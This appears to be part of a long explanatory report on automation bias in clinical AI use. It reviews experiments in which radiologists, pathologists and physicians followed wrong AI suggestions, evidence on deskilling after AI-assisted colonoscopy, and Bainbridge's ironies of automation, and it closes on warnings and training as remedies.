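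A poor second check can add nothing if the first checker relies on it. Suppose a lone checker misses 10% of faults, but misses 15% when relying on a colleague to check afterwards. If the colleague is rushed and catches only a third of the faults the first checker missed, the two together still miss 10%. The organisation has then paid for twice as many checks with no benefit, and its records make the work look safer than it is.

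One option is to use a second checker only where faults are common or especially harmful. Hospitals do this when they require two nurses only for certain medicines, and MASAI kept double reading only for the highest-scoring tenth of examinations. This saves the most time if the selection method is reliable, since a fault in the unselected group gets only one check.

Software can also do the second check. Long before MASAI, a British trial compared double reading with one reader using an older type of detection software. According to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, the trial randomly assigned women to one method, the other or both, and most received both. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reports that, among the 28,204 women in the main comparison, one reader with the software found 7.02 cancers per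 thousand women and two readers found 7.06. Using the software led to about five more recalls per thousand women. All the readers had at least six years' experience, so a less experienced reader might have done worse without a second reader.

An organisation can measure what its second checkers add by recording each verdict before the checkers confer. If the second person rarely finds anything new, the first may be very good, or both may be missing the same faults. Managers can find out which by following up the cases that both passed, and they need that evidence before they reassign the second checker.

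## How often do clinicians follow an AI reading that is wrong?

Students who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked missed more of the defects the robot had missed. Researchers have looked for the same effect in clinicians, using mammograms, brain scans, X-rays and written cases. In the usual experiment, clinicians judge a set of cases with an AI aid that is wrong on some of them. The researchers either plant the errors or choose cases on which real software failed, then measure the clinicians' accuracy on those cases.

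That accuracy means little unless we know how accurate the clinicians would have been without AI. Suppose clinicians give the wrong answer in 60 of 100 readings where the AI was wrong. If they would have got 40 wrong without AI, the aid added only 20 errors. The best comparison has the same people read the same cases with and without the aid, several weeks apart so that they forget the images. Half should start with the aid and half without it, since people may become quicker or more cautious with practice. Researchers can also randomly give some clinicians right advice and others wrong advice. This shows how much worse clinicians do with wrong advice than with right advice, but not how much worse they do than with no advice.

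### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the program. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

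When the AI's suggestion was correct, readers at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. On the 12 mammograms where it was wrong, inexperienced readers chose the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the 11 inexperienced readers had read mammograms for an average of five months and the 11 moderately experienced readers for 13 months. Only the five very experienced readers, who averaged nearly 11 years, resembled the radiologists who staff a screening programme. The inexperienced readers gave the program's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own ratings a median of two. They were also the most influenced when the program suggested too high a category, with an average bias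 score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, says in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that the very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. The 82% is their accuracy on other mammograms, with correct suggestions, not their accuracy without AI, which Dratsch and colleagues did not measure. Correct suggestions probably helped, so wrong ones probably lowered accuracy, compared with no advice, by less than the full difference. For example, if the inexperienced readers would have been right 60% of the time on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and correct ones raised it by 20.

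*Augmentation or erosion?* rates the experiment's internal validity as strong, partly because it compares each reader's performance under right and wrong advice. This rules out differences between readers as an explanation, but the experiment had no unaided reading for comparison. Still, it is hard to believe that trained readers would have rated only a fifth of these mammograms correctly without help, so the wrong suggestions almost certainly misled them. A wrong category doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to similar care.

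### Cancers that real software missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the National Health Service (NHS) breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, the same readers read them again with commercial software that marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women whose images it marked. The software was right about the other 32 cases.

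On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI (ten cancers) and 39% with it (five or six). These were experienced screening readers, and their missed cancers are more worrying than wrong BI-RADS ratings by trainees.

By contrast, readers did better with AI on the 14 false alarms, where specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Without AI, the typical reader would have recalled 11 of these 14 healthy women, so people also tended to misread the images that the software got wrong. If the study had not included unaided readings, the researchers would have seen only that readers using AI got 61% of these cases wrong, and might well have blamed the AI.

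The software's low scores may have reassured readers who were already worried, even though its marks were false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the software marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious in it without AI, and only two did so with AI.

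The order of the sessions is another possible explanation. Everyone read without AI first, and in the second session they recalled fewer women in both groups of cases where the AI was wrong. They may have become more reluctant to recall. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that eye-tracking showed changes in the readers' gaze only on cases where the AI was wrong, which is some evidence that the software played a part. But the changes were tiny. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Having half the readers start with AI would have better separated the two explanations.

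According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, researchers in Milan examined how often radiologists changed their decisions after deliberately wrong AI recommendations, and found that they followed the advice in about a third of cases.

### False findings on brain scans

A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. About 2% of people have one, so even accurate software may produce more false alarms than correct detections. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested how radiologists respond to these false alarms.

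Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with commercial software and once without, at least four weeks apart. Each session mixed scans with and without the software, so practice was unlikely to favour either method. On ten scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a looping vessel, as an aneurysm. On the other ten, it had marked only real aneurysms. The radiologists looked at the marks first, then rated each section of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present).

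The three least experienced readers, residents with a year or less in neuroradiology, rated the falsely marked places as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. With AI, they recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false findings, up from nine without it. Three board-certified radiologists changed less, from 18 clear ratings to 14, which could easily be due to chance. Three neuroradiologists gave 19 clear ratings both times.

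The false marks did not always lead to a wrong diagnosis. A resident who moved from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" still thought there was no aneurysm. The residents' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the fall was not statistically significant. The residents, whom the false marks influenced most, also gained the most from the correct marks, with their sensitivity rising from 69% to 100%.

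Kim and colleagues tested only commission errors. Omission errors might be a greater danger with this kind of software, because many of the readers assumed that it was designed to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted that an aneurysm was there.

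### Students and professionals reading X-rays

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Each participant read three X-ray examinations of arms and hands from a set of 21. Participants first said whether they saw anything abnormal. They answered again after seeing a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI, and a third time after seeing its diagnosis and percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

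Correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 percentage points among students and 14.7 among radiographers, while wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among radiographers. Rainey and colleagues report that the gain from correct feedback was statistically significant but the loss from wrong feedback was not. The radiographers made only 39 final decisions after wrong feedback, so the 4.3-point fall amounts to fewer than two decisions. The students seem to have been easier to persuade. They said they changed their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis 33% of the time, compared with 19% for radiographers.

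These losses are far smaller than the 60-point gap among Dratsch's inexperienced readers. Rainey's participants had already committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so the researchers could compare their accuracy before and after. The participants also had good reason to doubt an AI that was wrong so often. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. More than two-fifths of the participants looked at the X-rays on a mobile phone, and participants were right only 52% of the time before any feedback. Radiographers with proper screens might find it easier to reject a wrong diagnosis.

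### When the answer key is in doubt

Researchers can only tell that someone followed a wrong AI reading if they know the reading was wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on that judgement. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students labelled 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. Developers sometimes ask people without medical training to do this kind of labelling. The students worked once with AI and once without it, four weeks apart and in random order. In the AI session, they recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's.

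The 50 X-rays came from a public collection with existing labels, and the AI's answers matched those labels on 35 of them. Judged by the labels, 15.6% of the students' final answers matched a wrong AI answer, which is about half of the times the AI was wrong. One radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and judged 23 of them too uncertain to call. On the remaining 27, 7.8% of answers matched a wrong AI answer, or about a third of the times it was wrong. The students' answers were the same in both calculations. The new grades may not be better than the original labels, since the three graders often disagreed with one another.

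Because the students recorded their own answers first, we can also estimate how many of these mistakes the AI caused. By the original labels, about 400 final answers matched a wrong AI answer, but students changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's answer only 59 times. In at least 85% of the 400 cases, the student had already made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. Students also corrected 184 wrong answers after seeing the AI's.

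Results from high-school students don't show how often radiologists would follow a wrong AI reading. But anyone who agrees with a wrong reading may have been misled by it or may have made the same error without it, and researchers can't tell which happened if they record only the final answer.

### Wrong advice from a language model

A radiologist can check an AI's mark on an image by looking at that spot. A language model gives its diagnosis in fluent prose, and *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that checking it may take nearly as much reasoning as reaching a diagnosis without the model. Nobody seems to have tested that idea, but a randomised trial has tested what happens when the model's output is wrong.

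*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Under the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group a physician was in.

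In the newsletter AI-Rx, Patel reports average scores of 73.3% for physicians who received the errors and 84.9% for those who did not. Patel also reports a reduction of 14 percentage points. The two averages differ by 11.6 points, so the 14-point figure presumably reflects a statistical adjustment.

These averages probably understate the effect on a physician who read a wrong suggestion. If the three cases with errors account for the whole difference of 11.6 points, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and if only they could be misled, their scores on those cases would have been about 33 points lower.

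Some of that gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice, because the comparison group had correct suggestions. But that benefit may be small. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another randomised trial, in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model scored 92% by itself. If correct suggestions helped the physicians in Pakistan equally little, the wrong ones caused most of the gap.

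The course on AI did not fully protect the physicians, but we can't tell from the trial whether it helped, because all of them had taken it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups, so we shouldn't assume that physicians defer to AI more than to people.

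### The results side by side

The table summarises the main experiments. Their effects are on different scales, and only some of the comparisons include unaided reading.

| Study | Readers | Cases | Share with wrong advice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 50 mammograms | 12 of the last 40 | Correct ratings: 80–82% with right advice, 20–46% with wrong advice |
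| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | 60 mammograms | 28 of 60 | Sensitivity on cancers the AI missed: 71% unaided, 39% with AI. Specificity on its false alarms: 21% unaided, 39% with AI |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists | 20 brain scans | 10 of 20 | Falsely marked places rated certainly clear: residents 63% unaided, 23% with AI; neuroradiologists 63% both times |
| Rainey and colleagues | 54 students, 40 radiographers | 21 X-ray examinations, three per person | 9 of 21 | Accuracy after wrong feedback: down 9.6 points for students, 4.3 for radiographers |
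| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians | 6 written cases | 3 of 6, in one group | Average score: 73.3% with errors, 84.9% without |
| Baltay and colleagues | 51 high-school students | 50 knee X-rays | 15 of 50, by the original labels | Answers that changed after seeing the AI's: 59 from right to wrong, 184 from wrong to right |

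These experiments don't give a single rate at which clinicians follow wrong AI advice. The size of the effect depends on who is reading, whether the AI misses something or raises a false alarm, and whether the reader has already given an answer. But wrong advice did harm in several tasks, and the results for the cancers that the software missed show that long experience doesn't always prevent that harm.

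### Would clinicians do the same at work?

The experiments differ from ordinary work in ways that could exaggerate or understate the harm from wrong AI readings. In Dratsch's experiment, for example, the AI was simulated. Researchers who plant errors can put them on easy cases, which readers would normally get right, so following the AI lowers their accuracy more. Real software often fails on cases that people also find hard, as it did with the false alarms in Taib's study. A simulated aid may therefore exaggerate the harm. But a planted error can also be cruder than a real one, and readers may catch it more easily.

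The aids in all six experiments were wrong on 30% to 50% of the test cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the 30% in Dratsch's test set was far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The experiments therefore greatly overstate how often clinicians see a wrong reading. They may also understate how readily a clinician would follow one from software that has been right for months, because people who notice frequent errors tend to lose trust, as Rainey's participants did.

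The mammograms also included far more cancers than a clinic would see. In Taib's study, 40 of the 60 women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz's experiment suggested that radiologists recall women more readily when cancer is common. Jeremy Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, says that readers miss more as disease becomes rarer (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). In a real screening session, a reader who sees no mark on an image has good reason to expect that the woman is healthy. Laboratory tests may therefore understate omission errors. They probably overstate commission errors, since a false mark is more believable to a reader who has just seen a series of cancers.

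Small samples can make an effect look larger or smaller than it is. If we treat Dratsch's readers as a random sample, accuracy with wrong suggestions could plausibly be from 34% to 57% for very experienced readers and from 10% to 29% for inexperienced readers. These ranges allow for differences between readers but not for the chance that the 12 mammograms were unusual. Kim's groups had three readers each, so one unusual reader could create or hide an effect. Small studies with dramatic results are also more likely to attract attention than small studies that find nothing, which makes the published effects look larger.

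Finally, the readers knew that no patient would come to harm, so they may have put in less effort and accepted suggestions they would have questioned at work. They also had no colleague to catch their mistakes, unlike readers in a programme with double reading. But readers in experiments usually don't face the interruptions and long worklists of a normal day, which leave less attention for checking. The legal worries of Kim's radiologists would also matter more with a real patient, and would make them more likely to follow a false alarm.

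### From single errors to overall harm

Whether the AI does more good than harm also depends on how much it helps readers when it is right. In the earlier illustration, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. Suppose the software marks 48 of the cancers and misses 12. If readers' sensitivity on the 12 falls from 71% to 39%, as in Taib's study, they lose about four cancers that they would have found alone. If the marks raise their sensitivity on the other 48 by only eight percentage points, they gain about four, which offsets the loss. With any larger gain, the programme would find more cancers with the software than without it.

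Experiments that don't select cases for the AI's mistakes tend to find a net benefit from using AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and distinguished cancers from normal images better with AI than without it. In the MASAI trial, which tested AI in real screening, AI-supported reading detected more cancers with no increase in interval cancers. Other detections in that trial made up for any cancers missed through reliance on the software.

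An older technology shows that a benefit in tests may not carry over to practice. Hospitals in the United States widely adopted computer-aided detection, the kind of software that the British trial compared with a second reader. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane writes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the assumed benefit, and partly blames the way radiologists read alongside the software. This result could mean that readers trusted the software too much, but it could also mean that they ignored its correct marks or that the marks were not good enough.

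Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often clinicians follow a wrong AI reading in routine practice. Radiologists in the MASAI trial often overruled high AI scores, but the trial's totals don't show how often a low score led a radiologist to overlook a visible cancer. To find out, researchers need to know how similar radiologists would read similar images without seeing the score.

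A screening programme could learn this by hiding the AI's result on a random share of examinations, while still recording it. Among the cancers the software missed, researchers would then compare the share found by readers who saw its result with the share found by readers who did not. If the software misses 12 cancers in every 10,000 examinations, they would need about 60,000 examinations to have a good chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%. They would also need about two years of follow-up to learn which women had cancer. MASAI was larger, and its researchers could use the software to score the control group's images now. But the comparison would be less clear, because most low-scoring examinations in the AI group also had only one reader. A programme that used the same number of readers in both groups would avoid this problem.

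## Why do people defer to an AI aid, and do they lose skill?

A radiologist might, for several reasons, miss a visible cancer that the software left unmarked. She may look mainly where the software points, or save effort by not searching further. A low score from the software may influence how she interprets the image. She may expect the patient to be healthy because most women are, or trust the software because it is usually right. Psychologists have proposed all of these as causes of automation bias, and several can contribute to the same mistake. Researchers have tested each one, but some of the tests are weak.

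### Attention

In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that attention plays a central part in automation bias. People with several things to do tend to shift their attention from the task the machine covers to the others. If the machine then misses something, they are less likely to notice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this happens to experts as well as novices.

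*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an eye-tracking test using video from colonoscopy, a camera inspection of the large bowel. Viewers' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance when software marked possible growths. They may have searched less, or the marks may have led them straight to the right place, so the result doesn't establish any harm. A mammography experiment cited in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is more direct evidence that an aid can reduce effort, because people's own search got worse when they expected AI support.

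Eye-tracking can also miss a lapse of attention. The students who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already inspected looked at about the same area as those working alone, but noticed fewer of the defects.

### Effort, time pressure and anchoring

Checking an aid takes effort, so people who are short of time have more reason to skip the checking. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people depend more or less on automation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in pathology, the study of tissue samples. They also measured anchoring, the tendency of an early piece of information to pull later judgments towards it.

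The 28 participants were nearly all pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, a figure that helps laboratories decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

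Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the level that one type of DNA test requires. They counted the times when a participant's first estimate was on the correct side of the cut-off, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the participant's second estimate switched to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. The rate must have been higher when the AI was on the wrong side, because the 560 include images on which it was right.

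In another 29 cases, a participant moved from the wrong side to the correct side with the AI. Harmful reversals therefore outnumbered helpful ones, even though the AI improved the estimates on average. Without the countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

Anchoring is a matter of degree, so Rosbach and colleagues measured it with a weighted average. If *I* is the participant's unaided estimate, *A* is the AI's and *F* is the final one, then

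*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*

where *w* is the weight given to the AI. Someone who moves from 20% to 30% when the AI says 40% has given it a weight of 0.5. A statistical model based on this formula gave a weight of 0.55 to the participants' own estimates and 0.44 to the AI's.

Giving an adviser nearly half the weight is sensible if the adviser is independent and about as accurate as you are, so the weight of 0.44 isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Participants still moved towards the AI's figure, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own, which is better evidence of anchoring. But nobody estimated the images a second time without AI. People rarely give the same figure twice, and a fresh estimate will often be closer to a reasonably accurate AI's figure by coincidence, so 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence.

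Time pressure did not change the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. With the countdown, the weight participants gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate reliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The rise in the reliance score was statistically significant, but the score also counts moves away from the AI's estimate as reliance. For example, a participant who moves from 30% to 20% when the AI's estimate is 40% scores 0.33. Less steady estimates under the countdown may therefore explain part of the rise.

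Rosbach and colleagues also suggest that time pressure made the harmful reversals more severe, since the average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. With 19 cases in each group and a wide spread of errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure pathologists face at work, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

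### Rare faults

Radiologists may miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare, partly because the same finding then indicates a lower chance of cancer. Suppose a certain kind of shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. In a test set where half the women have cancer, a woman with the shadow has a 91% chance of having cancer. At a screening prevalence of 0.6%, her chance is about 6%. On a list of low-scoring examinations with one cancer per 750 women, it is just over 1%. It is sensible for radiologists to recall fewer women with such shadows for further tests as cancer becomes rarer, but they will then miss a larger share of the cancers that look like this.

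An AI aid can shift a reader's threshold in the same way. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues set an AI's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. On the test images, the AI flagged 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women. When the radiologists used it, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%, so both figures moved towards the AI's.

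The AI mostly led the radiologists to drop their suspicions. In their individual readings, they withdrew 168 flags and added only six. They were right to withdraw 111, but the other 57 were on images from women with cancer. Nearly all the withdrawn flags were for findings the radiologist had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. The radiologists seldom dropped findings they had rated 4 or 5.

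Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift in threshold from a general increase in mistakes. A shift trades one kind of error for another, and a screening programme might want it if its readers recall too many healthy women. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, but they also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. They always read the images without AI first, so familiarity with the images may have contributed to these changes.

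### Trust and the hard case

It is reasonable to trust an aid with a good record, but that record is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose software is right on 891 of 900 easy images and 59 of 100 hard ones, or 95% of them overall. A radiologist who gets 80 of the hard images right would do worse on them if she followed the software. But she is likely to feel least sure of herself on those same images.

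Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked ten radiology residents why they changed their ratings. The residents, who had three to twelve months' experience of breast imaging, gave each of 223 breasts a BI-RADS category and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they saw their answers next to the AI's output and could revise them, choosing one of three reasons for each revision.

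| Reason | Changed the category | Changed only their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 79 | 18 |
| Trusted the AI over their first judgment | 70 | 271 |
| Other or unclear | 67 | 36 |
| Total, out of 2,230 readings | 216 | 325 |

When the AI showed residents something they had overlooked, they could look at it and decide for themselves. Trust was the reason for a third of the changes in category and for most of the changes in confidence alone. Residents' confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, but their exact agreement with a panel of two experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%.

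They were also most easily persuaded when they were unsure, changing the category in about a quarter of the readings with a confidence of 1 or 2 but in only 3.6% of those with a confidence of 5. Of the 216 changes, 131 brought the rating closer to the experts' and 80 took it further away.

The software analysed only ordinary mammograms, while the residents also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. When the software found nothing, the residents lowered 67 ratings and raised only 12. Some of the 67 may have been good corrections, but a negative result based on less imaging than the residents had was a weak reason for reassurance.

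No group of residents reread the images without AI, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. Because the researchers planted no errors, the study also can't show how often trust led residents to follow a wrong reading. Trust may not be the only reason doctors agree with the AI. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker suggests that agreeing may feel safer to a doctor than having to defend overruling the AI.

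### Why experience protects only some of the time

In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four groups, from under five years' experience to over 15, and the reliance score fell by 0.06 from each group to the next. But the score doesn't distinguish good advice from bad, so experienced pathologists may also have ignored the AI more often when it was right.

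Results from radiology are mixed. False marks on brain scans did not sway the three neuroradiologists in Kim's study, but very experienced readers in Dratsch's mammography experiment chose the right category less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The experienced screening readers in Taib's study also did much worse with the software than without it on cancers the software had missed.

The type of error may explain much of this. A false mark shows the reader where to look, and a specialist who has seen many looping blood vessels can recognise one and dismiss the mark. If the software misses a tumour, the reader has to find it without a mark and then trust her own suspicion even though the software flagged nothing, which is hard if the signs are faint. Experience with a task also differs from experience with an aid. A veteran who has watched the software succeed for a year has more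 reason to trust it than one who first used it that morning in an experiment.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Clinicians who rely on AI may perform worse when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

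The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected such experienced clinicians to be less affected.

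The study was observational, and the introduction of AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, said that doctors with a heavier workload may have been tired or rushed. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

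Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, which makes it harder to rule out other differences.

The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 points. A clinic will often do worse after an unusually good three months, even if nothing has changed. This could explain why that clinic's rate fell the most, but it is a less convincing explanation for a fall at all four clinics.

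With the AI switched on, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% from before its introduction. This could be because the doctors had lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it, or because the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. The difference was also small enough to be due to chance.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to an on-screen prompt might search less actively without one, but could still find the same adenomas with more effort. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any decline seems to have been in detecting less dangerous growths.

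Budzyń and colleagues suggest that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used AI.

### Did later studies find the same fall?

The closest follow-up is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026). They tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

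| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors in the Norwegian group found polyps at nearly the same rate as before. Their odds of finding one were 7% lower after the AI was removed than before it arrived, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31%, which is outside that range, so a drop that large is unlikely in the Norwegian group. But the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss a decline limited to those.

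Inexperienced doctors had a higher detection rate while the AI was on. After it was turned off, their combined rate was still higher than at the start, but three doctors with low rates did 25 or fewer examinations each in the final phase, which raised the average. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change between the first and final phases, and so no sign that the group had lost skill or made a lasting gain.

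*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also found no decline. The study ran for three years at a single centre where half of the examination rooms had AI. In the rooms without it, doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. Neither this study nor the Norwegian one randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so both could have missed a small effect. But both lasted much longer than the Polish study, and their results suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill is less likely.

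### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The doctors in all of these studies learned to perform colonoscopies before they used AI. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had each done at least 100. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) raises a different concern, which she calls "never-skilling". If AI does the difficult parts of interpretation from the start, trainees may get too little practice at working through hard cases and finding out why they were wrong.

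Wu gives no data for this argument, and a before-and-after study like the Polish one couldn't test it, because a trainee who has always used AI has no earlier performance without it to compare. Researchers would need to train similar groups with and without AI, then test both without it. No one appears to have done this with radiologists yet. If Wu is right, the harm may also stay hidden longer in trainees than in experienced doctors, whose clinics can notice when their results fall. A trainee who performs well with AI may show no sign of a problem until the software fails.

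### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge connected these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to monitor the machine and take over in situations it can't handle. Those situations are rare and demand more skill than the routine work did. But people keep a skill by using it, and automation has removed the routine work that gave them practice. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated system can draw on skills they learned by working manually, which later generations won't have.

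Her claim about hard cases has some support in medical imaging. In Taib's study, the images of healthy women that the software wrongly marked were also hard for people reading without the software. A reader whose job is to correct software will often face images like these.

The evidence that skill fades is weaker. The Polish result fits her argument, but the two later studies don't. None is a strong test of it, because the software took away little practice. Doctors who used it still steered the camera and inspected the whole bowel themselves, and those in the Polish study also worked without it on some days. Her argument applies more directly where a machine does the whole task and a person only reviews the result.

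AI route planning could leave future Mars rover drivers with less practice at planning drives. The engineers who reviewed Claude's route knew the work from planning drives themselves. If AI drafts most routes in future, new drivers will learn mainly by reviewing them, and may have to plan a drive from scratch only when the terrain is too unusual for the model.

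## Which arrangements make people better at catching AI errors?

Bainbridge expected automation to leave people with the hardest cases and less practice at handling them. A hospital can prepare image readers for those cases, change what they see while they judge an image, or check their decisions afterwards. Each of these measures works if they reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones.

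### Warnings and training

The simplest remedy is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, randomly assigned 92 radiologists to seven groups and gave them 15 mammograms to rate. Everyone could click a button to see a suggested BI-RADS category for each breast. The radiologists believed that an AI had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had written them and made 8 of the 30 wrong. To test the effect of attitude, the researchers showed one group a video about the strengths of medical AI, one a video about its pitfalls, one a video about both, and one no video. To test the effect of explanations, they gave one of the other three groups none, let another open a heatmap of suspicious areas, and let the last open both the heatmap and a chart of features such as a lump's shape and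 density.

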